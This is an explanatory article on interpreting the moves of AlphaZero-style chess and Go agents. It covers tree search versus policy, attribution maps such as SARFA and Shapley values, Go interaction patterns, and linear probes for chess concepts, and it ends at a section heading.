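# Explaining the moves of AlphaZero-style chess and Go agents

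## How these agents choose a move, and what an explanation could be about

AlphaZero is a program that the research company DeepMind built in 2017 to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It combines a neural network, which evaluates a position in a single pass, with a tree search, which tries out continuations. It learned each game by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that it played all three games above human level within 24 hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. AlphaZero-style agents are programs that follow the same design.

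An AlphaZero-style agent outputs a move and a few numbers, but no reasons. Chess players who want to learn from it, and researchers who want to know what a network has learned, have to work out the reasons themselves. Their methods include marking the pieces a move depended on, looking for human concepts in the network, altering the network's internals to see how the move changes, and describing the idea behind the move in words. What each method can establish depends on how the agent chooses a move.

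### From the board to the move

AlphaZero's network receives the board as a stack of grids, called planes, with one cell per square. Each plane records one kind of fact, such as where the player's own knights stand. A chess position is encoded in 14 planes (one for each of the six kinds of piece on each side, plus two for repetitions). The stack holds the last eight positions, and seven more planes encode the colour to move, the castling rights and two move counts, for a total of 119. The Go input has only 17 planes. None of the chess planes encodes king safety, pawn structure or any other idea from a chess book, so if the network has such ideas, it must compute them.

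The network processes the planes layer by layer, computing numbers called activations, and produces two outputs. The policy is a probability for every legal move. The value is a single number that estimates how the game will end, on a scale where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. A program could stop there and play the move with the highest probability. Some experiments do this, so the network alone determines the move.

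AlphaZero then runs a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which consists of many short simulations. Each simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves through the tree of continuations examined so far until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once. Its policy output gives the starting probabilities for the moves from there, and the search adds its value output to the running average of every move on the path, with the sign reversed for the opponent's moves. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move. In matches, it had a minute per move and examined about 80,000 chess positions a second. When the time is up, it plays the move that the simulations visited most often.

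A fixed rule decides which move a simulation follows at each position. It takes the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move. P is the policy's probability for the move, also called its prior. n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all the moves available in that position. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. A move with a high prior and few visits gets a large second term, which shrinks as its visits add up. After that, the search keeps choosing the move only if its average value is high enough. Because √N keeps growing, the search will eventually try a move it has neglected.

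As an example of the rule, suppose c is 1.5 and an unvisited move has a Q of 0. Move A has a prior of 0.60 and a value of 0.10, while move B has a prior of only 0.05 but a value of 0.40. For simplicity, we assume that every visit to a move returns the same value, and we leave out the other legal moves, which share the remaining 0.35 of the probability. Both scores start at 0, and the tie goes to A because it has the higher prior.

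| Visits to A | Visits to B | Score of A | Score of B | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.550 | 0.075 | A |
| 16 | 0 | 0.312 | 0.300 | A |
| 17 | 0 | 0.306 | 0.309 | B |
| 17 | 1 | 0.312 | 0.559 | B |
| 17 | 23 | 0.416 | 0.420 | B |
| 17 | 24 | 0.420 | 0.419 | A |

The search spends its first 17 visits on A. It then tries B, the network evaluates the resulting position at 0.40, and B's score jumps. B gets the next 23 visits before the search returns to A. After 800 simulations, B has roughly 717 visits and A about 83, so the agent plays B, even though its policy gave B a probability of only 5%. If the search stops after 30 simulations, A still has the most visits and the agent plays A, but if it stops after 40, the agent plays B.

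So the agent's move can differ from the network's first preference even when, as here, both come from the same network. The policy rated A higher from the position before the move, while the value rated B higher from the position one move later. An explanation method that examined only the policy would here explain a move the agent did not play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) made the same point in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, where they chose to analyse both AlphaZero's network and its search because the two play different roles in deciding the move.

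Chess programs before AlphaZero scored a position by minimax. They assumed the best play by both sides, so a move's score was the evaluation at the end of a single line, called the principal variation. AlphaZero instead averages its evaluations of all the positions it has examined below a move. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel out in this average, whereas minimax propagates the largest error to the root of the search tree. This matters for explanation because an AlphaZero-style agent's principal variation is only the most visited path through the search, and the move's score also depends on many positions outside that path.

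### What training rewards

AlphaZero begins with random parameters, at which stage its policy and value are noise. It plays games against itself and runs the search at every move. For each position it stores π, the share of the root visits that each move received, and when the game is over it adds z, the result. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to make the following quantity small:

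loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared gap between the value v and the actual result z. The term −π · log p is smallest when the policy p matches the visit shares π. The last term only keeps the parameters from growing large. The updated network then plays the next games. For chess, this cycle ran for nine hours and 44 million games.

AlphaZero varies its training games in two ways. It picks each move with probability proportional to the move's visit count, whereas in a match it always plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the priors at the root, so that the search sometimes tries moves that the policy rates as unlikely.

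In the example above, the visit shares are about 0.10 for A and 0.90 for B. Training on that position raises the policy's probability for B from 0.05 towards 0.90, and a later version of the network may well rank B first in a single pass, without the search that the earlier version needed. There is then no tree of variations to show where the move came from, which is a good part of why researchers look inside the network rather than just printing the search.

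The policy is trained to predict how earlier searches distributed their visits among moves, and the value is trained to predict who won. Neither target includes a reason for a move. If the network develops something like a concept of king safety, it does so because the concept helps predict one or both targets, and that concept may not match the way a chess teacher would describe it.

### Leela, KataGo and Stockfish

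DeepMind has not released AlphaZero, and much of the work on explaining AlphaZero-style play uses other engines. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source re-implementation of AlphaZero for chess. KataGo, an open-source Go engine, is also AlphaZero-style, with additions for Go such as a network that also predicts the final score. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine on the main computer rating list in 2026, is not AlphaZero-style. It has no policy and no Monte Carlo search, and still uses minimax with shortcuts that skip provably irrelevant branches.

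With Leela, it is especially important to say whether a result concerns the network or the engine. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied a version whose network has 15 layers and handles each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. Their main claims concern the policy without search, which is still a strong player and reached a rating of 2,237 in rapid games as a bot on the website Lichess. (Ratings here follow the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means the stronger player can expect about three quarters of the points.) But the policy alone is weaker than the engine and will sometimes choose a different move.

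Studies of explanation use Stockfish to define human concepts and to judge whether a move is good. The older version that AlphaZero defeated evaluated a position as a weighted sum of handcrafted features, such as material (the total worth of each side's pieces), mobility (how freely they can move), king safety and pawn structure. Anyone could print the sum and see which feature decided the evaluation, and researchers who look for human concepts in AlphaZero have taken many of their definitions from such lists. The current version has no such list because it evaluates positions with a neural network, as *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes. Stockfish scores positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. By the Lichess formula that Press and Golubev cite, a lead of 75 to 125 centipawns corresponds to a winning chance of roughly 57 to 61 per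 cent. Engine lines are counted in plies, where one ply is a move by one player.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, AlphaZero's forerunner, played the best-known move of this kind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the strongest Go player of the preceding decade, by four games to one in Seoul. Like AlphaZero, it combined networks with a tree search, but it had not learned from self-play alone. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaGo drew at first on databases of games, and only its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did without them.

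Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. A group of stones stays on the board as long as it has liberties, which are empty points next to it, and the opponent captures it by filling the last one. In a ladder, one side keeps reducing a group to a single liberty as the stones zigzag across the board. Whether the group escapes may depend on one stone at the far end, so ladders are a popular test of whether a network reads ahead. With move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone set diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge, on the fifth line from the edge. Players are usually taught that this is one line too high, because it leaves the opponent a large strip of territory along the side. Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake.

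The move has often been quoted as a one in 10,000 choice. Google wrote in its account of the match that, on its data, this was the chance of the move "being played by a human". Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations and gave the chance of a player selecting that move. The figure is therefore a machine's estimate of how often a human player would choose the move in that position, not of how likely AlphaGo was to play it or how good it was. Google gave the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played and which led to AlphaGo's only loss.

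AlphaGo could produce such a figure because of how its policy network was trained. Google said in its announcement of the program, *AlphaGo*, that it had trained the networks on 30 million moves from expert games, until they predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time. For each point on the board, such a network outputs something close to the probability that an expert would play there. Neither of the two statements specifies which network produced the figure, but the policy network is the obvious candidate. It also supplied the priors in AlphaGo's search tree, according to a reader's summary of the original paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). If the figure was the move's prior, the case resembles move B in the example above, but with a far lower prior. The rest of the system would have chosen a move that the policy network had almost ruled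 out.

The number would mean something else for AlphaZero, whose policy was trained without human games. A prior of one in 10,000 would be a prediction, based on earlier self-play, that the search will spend almost no visits on the move.

### Game, search and network

The one in 10,000 figure measures how unusual move 37 was, but it doesn't explain why AlphaGo played it. An explanation could be about the game, the search or the network, and a good explanation of one may not explain the others.

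A chess position from Schut and colleagues illustrates all three. In chess notation, a letter names the piece (Q for queen, R for rook), a letter and a number name the square, and x marks a capture. Most players would choose Rxh5 for White, a rook capture on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start. AlphaZero plays Qc1 instead.

According to Schut and colleagues, Qc1 is good in the game because White can regroup the pieces to the queenside, which is the only plan that keeps the advantage. This is a claim about chess that a strong engine or a grandmaster can check, and it would hold however the player chose the move.

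An explanation could also describe what the search found, in the form of lines and visit counts. Schut and colleagues print a fragment of AlphaZero's calculation, with a main line of fifteen plies that begins with Qc1 and a king move by Black, and shorter branches for two other replies. The main line ends with the verdict that White is better. These lines accurately record positions that the program examined, but they don't show what is better about White's final position, because the search stopped there and took a number from the network. With the old Stockfish, one could at least have read the individual entries in its evaluation of that position.

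The third question is what the network computed, which includes what properties of the position its activations represent and how these led to the policy for Qc1 and the values of positions deeper in the search. Most explanation methods for these agents are meant to answer this question. Its answers are the hardest of the three to check, because even grandmasters don't know in advance what the network computed.

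Accounts of move 37 easily confuse whether the move was good with why AlphaGo chose it. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that a hundred or so moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and calls this a display of foresight. But the stone's later usefulness cannot show whether AlphaGo's search or network represented that use when it played the move, since a stone on a generally good point will often turn out to be well placed. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), a review of the game with KataGo, reports that KataGo would have made one exchange first and then played the same move. This supports the view that the move was good, but it is little evidence of why AlphaGo, which had different networks and training, chose it.

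### Plausible or faithful, encoded or used

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a knowledgeable reader, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the move. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction between explanations that reflect the model's computation and "some alternative rationalisation".

When the opponent has castled kingside, AlphaZero often advances its h-pawn to h6. Chess masters explain, as Press and Golubev relate, that the pawn restricts the king. A white pawn on h6 does take g7 away from a king on g8, so the explanation is plausible, and as a remark about the game it is probably right. But it might not be faithful to the network's computation. Perhaps the network raises the probability of the advance because a pawn on h6 is two steps from promotion and so tends to win endgames, and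 the king's position hardly affects the computation. The moves would be the same in both cases, so watching the games can't distinguish them. One possible test is to change the king's position, or the network's representation of it, and see whether the pawn still advances.

A plausible explanation can be useful even when nobody has tested it for faithfulness. For example, it can teach a student to look for the h-pawn's advance. Press and Golubev, who use language models to generate explanations of engine moves, score how well the chess ideas carry over to new positions. They state that this score does not measure whether the ideas reproduce the engine's internal reasoning. Plausible explanations cause problems only when someone treats a high plausibility score as evidence of how the engine chose its move.

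Similarly, a network can encode a concept without using it. A concept is encoded if a simple model, called a probe, can predict it from the activations, and used if altering its internal representation changes the agent's choice of move. Suppose a probe can tell from a chess network's activations, almost without error, whether White has a passed pawn, which is a pawn with no enemy pawn ahead of it on its own file or the files next to it. In some position, the network's favourite move is to put a rook behind that pawn, as chess books recommend. The probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network chose the rook move because of it. If removing that information from the activations leaves the probability of the rook move unchanged, the network encoded the passed pawn but did not use it for this move. If the probability collapses, that is some evidence that it did. McGrath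 and colleagues acknowledge that their own probes measure a correlation between human concepts and the network's representation "and not causation in any forms".

Even a positive result of this kind applies only to the part of the agent that the experiment changed. An intervention may cut the policy's probability for the rook move from 0.60 to 0.05 without changing the agent's move, because the search can still give most of its visits to a move with a probability that low. In the example above, move B started at 0.05 and received nine tenths of the visits.

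## Which pieces or stones a move depended on

A chess player can find out whether a move depends on a piece by imagining that piece gone and checking whether the move still works. Attribution methods apply this idea to an agent, scoring each piece, stone or square by how much it contributed to a move or an evaluation. Researchers call a board coloured by these scores a saliency map. Most of these methods change the board, run the agent again and compare the outputs. They don't use the network's activations, so they work on any engine, and much of the evidence for them comes from Stockfish.

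### Removing one piece at a time

The simplest score for a piece is the drop in the move's value when the piece is removed. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where this score is misleading. Stockfish plays the white bishop to b6 (Bb6), where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight on a4 guards b6. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse whatever the move, so the value of Bb6 falls and the score marks the queen as important. A score based on changes in the whole policy has a different problem. Removing a black pawn on c6 makes another move, Bb4, more attractive and leaves Bb6 as good as before, but this score still marks the pawn as important.

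Puri and colleagues propose a score, SARFA, that should ignore both pieces. It starts from Q(a), the agent's value for each legal move a, and converts these values into shares that add up to 1:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(b)), summed over all legal moves b

The first ingredient, specificity, is Δp, the fall in the chosen move's share when the piece disappears. If every move loses the same amount of value, the shares stay as they were and Δp is 0. The second ingredient, relevance, concerns only the other moves. The method computes their shares among themselves with and without the piece, and measures the gap between the two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when they match. It then sets K = 1 / (1 + D), so K is close to 1 when the piece hardly affects the choice among the alternatives. The score is the harmonic mean of the two ingredients, which is low if either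 of them is low:

score = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

For example, if the chosen move has a Q of 4 and each of 20 alternatives has a Q of 1, the formula gives the chosen move a share of 0.50.

| Piece removed | Effect on the values | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Every move loses 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Knight | The chosen move falls from 4 to 1 | 0.453 | 1 | 0.624 |
| Pawn | One alternative rises from 1 to 5 | 0.287 | 0.375 | 0.325 |

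The map no longer highlights the queen, as intended. The pawn still gets about half the knight's score, although removing the pawn didn't change the chosen move's value. The relevance term lowers the scores of such pieces but may not remove them from the map.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty chess players rated between 1600 and 2000, who tried to solve fifteen puzzles. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods.

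| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Older method: change in policy or value | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Older method: drop in the move's value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

People did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, and worse with either of the older kinds. (The paper's text has the last kind marginally better than no map, but its figures show the opposite.) If the 600 answers were divided evenly, each percentage is based on about 150, so a gain of 16 points is probably not luck. But a map of the pieces behind the winning move is a hint, and circles drawn by a strong player who had never seen the engine's output might help just as much.

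A second test has the same limit. Three experts, all rated above 2200, marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA scored a marked piece above an unmarked one about 92 per cent of the time (an area under the curve of 0.92). This is good evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful, since Stockfish might depend on pieces that the experts overlooked.

For Go, Puri and colleagues used MiniGo, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's method with additions from AlphaZero. In one position, SARFA highlighted four white stones and the black stones that could help capture them, while an older method highlighted almost the whole board. An appendix adds chess maps for an agent listed as "LeelaZero". The MiniGo and LeelaZero examples are illustrations, and the tests with players and experts all used Stockfish.

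SARFA also needs a value for every legal move, which is harder to get from an AlphaZero-style agent than from Stockfish. The agent's search visits some moves only once or twice and others never, so many of the values would be poor estimates. One could use the policy's probabilities instead, but the map would then explain only which moves the network rates highest before the search.

### Sharing the credit

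Removing pieces one at a time also double-counts the value that pieces create by working together. Suppose that a queen alone adds 2 to White's evaluation, a bishop alone adds 0.5, and the two together add 6 because they threaten mate. With both on the board, removing only the queen lowers the evaluation by 5.5, and removing only the bishop lowers it by 4. These drops add up to 9.5, which is more than the 6 that the two pieces add together.

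The Shapley value, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the members of a team, avoids this double counting. It adds the pieces to the board one by one, in every possible order, and averages what each piece adds when it arrives. For a piece i among n pieces,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of pieces other than i, where |S| is the number of pieces in S and f is the evaluation of a board that holds only the pieces in a given set. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the pieces in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

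With two pieces there are only two orders. The queen adds 2 if it comes first and 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3.75. The bishop adds 0.5 if it comes first and 6 − 2 = 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.25. The two values add up to 6, as they should.

The interaction term is the value the two pieces add together beyond their separate contributions, 6 − 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. The Shapley value gives half of it, 1.75, to each piece, so the queen scores 3.75 and the bishop 2.25. These scores alone don't show that more than half of White's advantage comes from the combination, because a queen and a bishop that contributed 3.75 and 2.25 independently would get the same scores.

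Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, applies SHAP, a standard method for computing Shapley values, to chess. His scores explain the evaluation of a position, not the choice of a move. The main engine is again Stockfish, version 17.1, which gets five seconds for the original position and a tenth of a second for each altered one. Spinnato converts its centipawn scores into White's chance of winning, between 0 and 1, so that a forced mate doesn't produce an enormous number.

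Both kings stay on the board because no engine can evaluate a position without them. A board with only the kings counts as 0.5, a draw, and the other pieces' scores add up to the difference between 0.5 and the real evaluation. Some of the altered boards are illegal, for example because the side to move is already giving checkmate. Spinnato then gives the move to the other side, and if the board is still illegal, he scores it 0.5. The number of boards doubles with every piece, so the practical limit is about 14 pieces besides the kings, fewer than most middlegame positions have. A position with 14 takes about five minutes on a laptop.

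The evidence consists of worked examples. In one, a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes 0.32 to Black's side, while White's freer rook contributes 0.56 to White's. The only result for an AlphaZero-style engine comes from a position in a 2018 game between Stockfish and AlphaZero. Stockfish scores a white rook much higher than the black queen, whereas Leela scores the two about equally. Spinnato acknowledges that the maps were not tested on players.

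Another example shows how hard the scores are to read. In a position that Black is winning, a white pawn on f4 gets a score in Black's favour because White would give mate on several of the altered boards that lack the pawn, though those boards may lack other pieces too. As Spinnato warns, a piece's score is an average over many boards and does not measure how the evaluation changes when only that piece is removed from the actual position, though most players would probably read it that way.

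### Patterns of stones in Go

A Go stone's significance depends largely on the stones around it, and two studies of value networks looked for stones that act together. *Explaining AlphaGo* (Ling, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, to examine which stones on the board a new move acts together with, whether as allies or as targets.

The researchers first trained student networks to predict the value network's output from part of the board, either one of four 13 by 13 corners or one of nine 10 by 10 regions. They used these networks to find the region where the new stone had the greatest effect. They then compared the activations with and without the new stone and traced the differences back to the other stones. They give no figure for how closely the students reproduced the value network's output.

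Four-dan players marked how strongly each stone was related to the new one. Their marks had a Jaccard similarity of 0.3633 with the extracted scores, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical distributions. Players also gave the maps an average rating of 3.7, where 3 means acceptable and 4 means good. Ling and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for such a map. They also don't compare their maps with a simple baseline, such as scoring stones by their distance from the new one, so it is hard to say whether 0.36 is a good result.

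Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, extracted the interaction terms themselves, from KataGo's value network. For a set S of stones, the interaction is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

where v(T) is White's advantage (the logarithm of its odds of winning) when only the stones in T remain. For the queen and the bishop, the formula gives the 3.5 found above. Zhou and colleagues call this an AND pattern, because all its stones must be present for it to have any effect. They added OR patterns, which take effect if at least one of their stones is present.

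In each position they chose ten stones, five of each colour, and treated the rest as fixed background. They ran the network on all 1,024 boards made by keeping or removing these stones, then searched for a set of patterns that accounted for the outputs with the smallest total effect. More than 90 per cent of the possible patterns had small effects, but that still left 100 to 250 patterns for a single board.

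Zhou and colleagues report that the patterns match the network's output well on the 1,024 boards, but they show the error only as a shaded band in a graph and give no overall figure. The match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the formula they print for this comparison sums over all possible AND and OR patterns. Ten stones allow about 2,000 of these, which could reproduce almost any 1,024 numbers. A small error from the strong patterns alone would be better evidence that the network's judgement has a simple structure.

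Since hundreds of patterns are too many to learn from, they also scored 50 groups of stones, which they chose with guidance from professional players who were co-authors of the paper. The players recognised some of the results. In one position, adding a certain white stone to a group lowered the group's score for White, and the players agreed that the stone was a wasted move. Other results puzzled them. In the same game, one group of three stones scored 1.00 in White's favour, while another, which shared two of those stones, scored 1.15 in Black's favour.

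Zhou and colleagues present the puzzling groups as possible new insights into Go, but the groups could equally be artifacts of the method. The study provides no evidence to tell which.

### Boards the network has never met

One reason to doubt the method is that it depends on positions that do not occur in play. Real games have about as many black stones as white ones, but removing stones can leave five of one colour and none of the other among the ten. The network's average score levelled off on such lopsided boards, which produced strong patterns of many stones. Part of what Zhou and colleagues first extracted therefore came from the removals, and they had to subtract a correction for each degree of imbalance.

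Besides making the input unfamiliar, adding or removing a single chess piece is likely to change the nature of a position drastically, as *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2023) points out. Even a network that judged the new position perfectly would be judging a different problem. AlphaZero's input also includes the last eight positions, so an experimenter has to remove the piece from all of them, or the history will show it vanishing without a capture.

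Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the network's numbers, without altering the board position. Hammersborg and Strümke tried one of them, Grad-CAM, on open-source Leela networks. It highlighted important pieces but missed others that they think the network must have used.

Their own method trains a network on incomplete boards so that it can handle missing pieces. They put a masking module in front of a new copy of the original network. For each position, the module outputs a probability that each piece stays visible, draws a random mask from these probabilities, and passes on only the pieces the mask keeps. The copy learns to reproduce the original's policy, while a penalty trains the module to show as few pieces as possible. The pieces that stay visible are then the ones needed to reproduce the policy.

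A drawback is that the map explains the copy, which may depend on different pieces from the original network even when both prefer the same moves. A stronger penalty makes the map sparser but usually makes the copy less accurate. The module also sees the whole board, so its choice of what to show could in principle carry information about what it hides, although Hammersborg and Strümke say that information the module removes can never reach the copy.

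A simpler remedy is to move a piece instead of removing it. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* does this with an adaptation of LIME, a method that fits a simple model to an agent's outputs on many altered inputs. On 102 puzzles it performed about as well as existing techniques, and unlike them it could score the king's importance. This matters for questions such as whether AlphaZero advances its h-pawn because of the enemy king, which can't be answered by removing pieces. One can also leave every piece in place and alter the network's activations for a single square.

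### Sensible maps and wrong stories

Even an accurate score only identifies a piece as important and doesn't show its role in the move. In one of Puri and colleagues' examples, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7, and the map highlights the queen, a rook and a bishop. The king must capture the queen, and the rook then gives mate on h5 because the bishop guards the escape square g6. Puri and colleagues supplied this explanation from their knowledge of chess, since the map doesn't contain it. They also note that SARFA cannot mark an empty square or an open file as important, because there is nothing there to remove.

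In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied how people interpret saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used the maps as evidence. In 40 of these claims, researchers had used the map to infer what the agent had learned. Only three came with further evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations on networks that play Atari games without search. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A map that highlights a gap in the wall suggests that the agent has learned to aim at gaps. When the researchers shifted or mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not reliably follow the gap, even when they moved the ball and paddle too, so the map had depended on where things were on the screen.

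In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, ran it backwards, reset it or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse, to different degrees, while the highlighting stayed almost the same. So the display affected the agent's play, but the maps could not show how. The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, but they found essentially no link between an enemy's distance and its saliency.

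Not all of this applies to chess and Go. Many Atari maps are made by blurring pixels, which produces images that no game state could generate, whereas removing a piece at least yields another board. But people still infer an explanation from the map in the same way, and a reader who already knows the tactic will very easily find it there.

Move-specific scores such as SARFA do not solve this problem. They narrow down which pieces matter for the move, but the reader still has to explain why those pieces matter. Atrey and colleagues recommend turning the explanation into a prediction and testing it by changing the game. For Bb6, the explanation is that the knight matters because it guards b6. If so, the engine should still play Bb6 when the knight is on another square where it guards b6, but not when the knight is on a square where it doesn't. A single trial would not be conclusive, because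 moving the knight also changes what else it attacks and blocks. An experimenter would need to test many positions, changing whether the knight guards b6 and as little else as possible.

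## Human concepts that can be read from the network

A saliency map can highlight a knight but can't show that it guards b6. If the network computes concepts like this, they must be somewhere in its activations. Researchers look for them with probes, small models that predict a concept from the activations. McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero's network, not its search, for about 200 chess concepts and tracked each one throughout the network's training.

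### How a probe works

Here, a concept is a function that takes a position and returns a number. The bishop-pair concept returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other concepts return a score, such as how much more mobile one side's pieces are than the other's. A program computes all these numbers, so nobody has to label positions by hand.

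McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, including its total score and its scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They chose this old version because chess writers had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. They wrote another 116 themselves, for things like forks, pins, doubled pawns and whether a side can capture the enemy queen.

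The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, the researchers drew 100,000 positions to train each probe, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, which left a little over 50,000 training positions for the rarest one.

They then ran the positions through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations after each of its 20 layers. A layer has 256 activations for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in all. The probe is a weighted sum of these:

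prediction = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

The z's are the activations, the w's are the weights the probe learns, and b is a constant. Training chooses the weights that minimise

average of (prediction − c)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

where c is the true value of the concept. The second term charges the probe for every weight it uses, at a rate set by λ, so most weights end up at zero. This is called sparse regression. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe also squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed throughout.

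The score for a numerical concept is r², computed on the test positions:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − prediction)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Here c̄ is the average value of the concept. A probe that is always right scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. Suppose four positions have king-safety scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and two probes make these predictions:

| True value | Probe on layer 10 | Probe on the raw board |
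|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Sum of squared errors | 2 | 10 |

The average is 0, so the bottom of the fraction is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The probe on layer 10 has an r² of 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, and the probe on the raw board has 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 90 per cent scores 0.8.

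McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer of many copies of the network, saved at different points during a million training steps. The scores for each concept form a grid that shows when in training the concept became readable and at which layer.

### What AlphaZero learned, when and where

Most of the scores appear only in graphs, but McGrath and colleagues describe the pattern for a number of concepts.

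| Concept | How well the probes read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers, from 64,000 steps on |
| One side can capture the other's queen | High |
| The opponent threatens mate in one | High, and rises through the whole network |
| One side's piece count | Easy at every layer and at every stage of training, even from the raw board |
| Difference between the piece counts | Readable only after training, and better in deeper layers |
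| Stockfish's material score | Falls in the later layers after 100,000 steps |
| Stockfish's threats and imbalance scores | Peak in an early layer, then drop sharply |
| Own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Low even at its peak |

(Imbalance is a bonus for particular combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight.)

For many concepts, the scores stay low until about 32,000 training steps and then rise quickly. In the trained network, they usually climb over the first ten layers and then level off. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network computes these concepts early, and that the later layers either select moves or compute things that are not on the researchers' list of concepts. A second training run from a different random start gave matching results.

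The drops in later layers are harder to interpret. The network may use the threats score as an intermediate result and then discard it, or it may keep the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Either way, a study of only the last layer would have missed the threats score.

The few concepts that the probes read badly are disproportionately about pawns. This may be because there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces, so a probe has to use many activations to count them, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The same effect appears with the difference between the two sides' piece counts. A weighted sum over the raw board could give it exactly, by adding the values of one side's pieces and subtracting the other's. But the sparse probe couldn't read it before the network was trained, because the penalty keeps the probe from using a weight for every piece on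 every square. At least for this concept, part of what the network learned was to pack the information into fewer activations.

A probe's errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe predicted a much better score for White than Stockfish's evaluation function gave, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because the engine's search plays out exchanges before it evaluates. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. For the probe to match Stockfish's scores in these positions, AlphaZero's network would have had to ignore the captures too.

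### Why the network cannot add information

The network computes its activations from the board alone, so they can't contain anything about the position that the board doesn't. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

information about c in the activations ≤ information about c in the board

The rising scores seem impossible because a layer can lose information but never create it, and Stockfish's code can compute all of its concepts exactly from the board.

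A layer can make information that is already on the board easier for a linear probe to read. Suppose the concept is whether a white rook attacks the black queen along a file. On the raw board, the probe's weighted sum gives a rook on e1 the same weight wherever the queen stands, so it can't count the rook only when the queen is on the e-file. If some layer computes an activation that is 1 when a white rook and the black queen are on the same file with nothing between them, the probe can read the concept from that number alone.

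McGrath and colleagues link r² to predictive V-information, the amount of information that a model with limited computing ability can extract. For a model that can only form weighted sums, this amount is proportional to the best r² it can reach. A rise in r² between two layers therefore means that the network has done part of the computation of the concept between them.

The probe is kept simple because a large neural network could learn to compute king safety by itself, even from the raw board. Its success on AlphaZero's activations would therefore not be evidence that AlphaZero represents king safety.

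### Ruling out a clever probe

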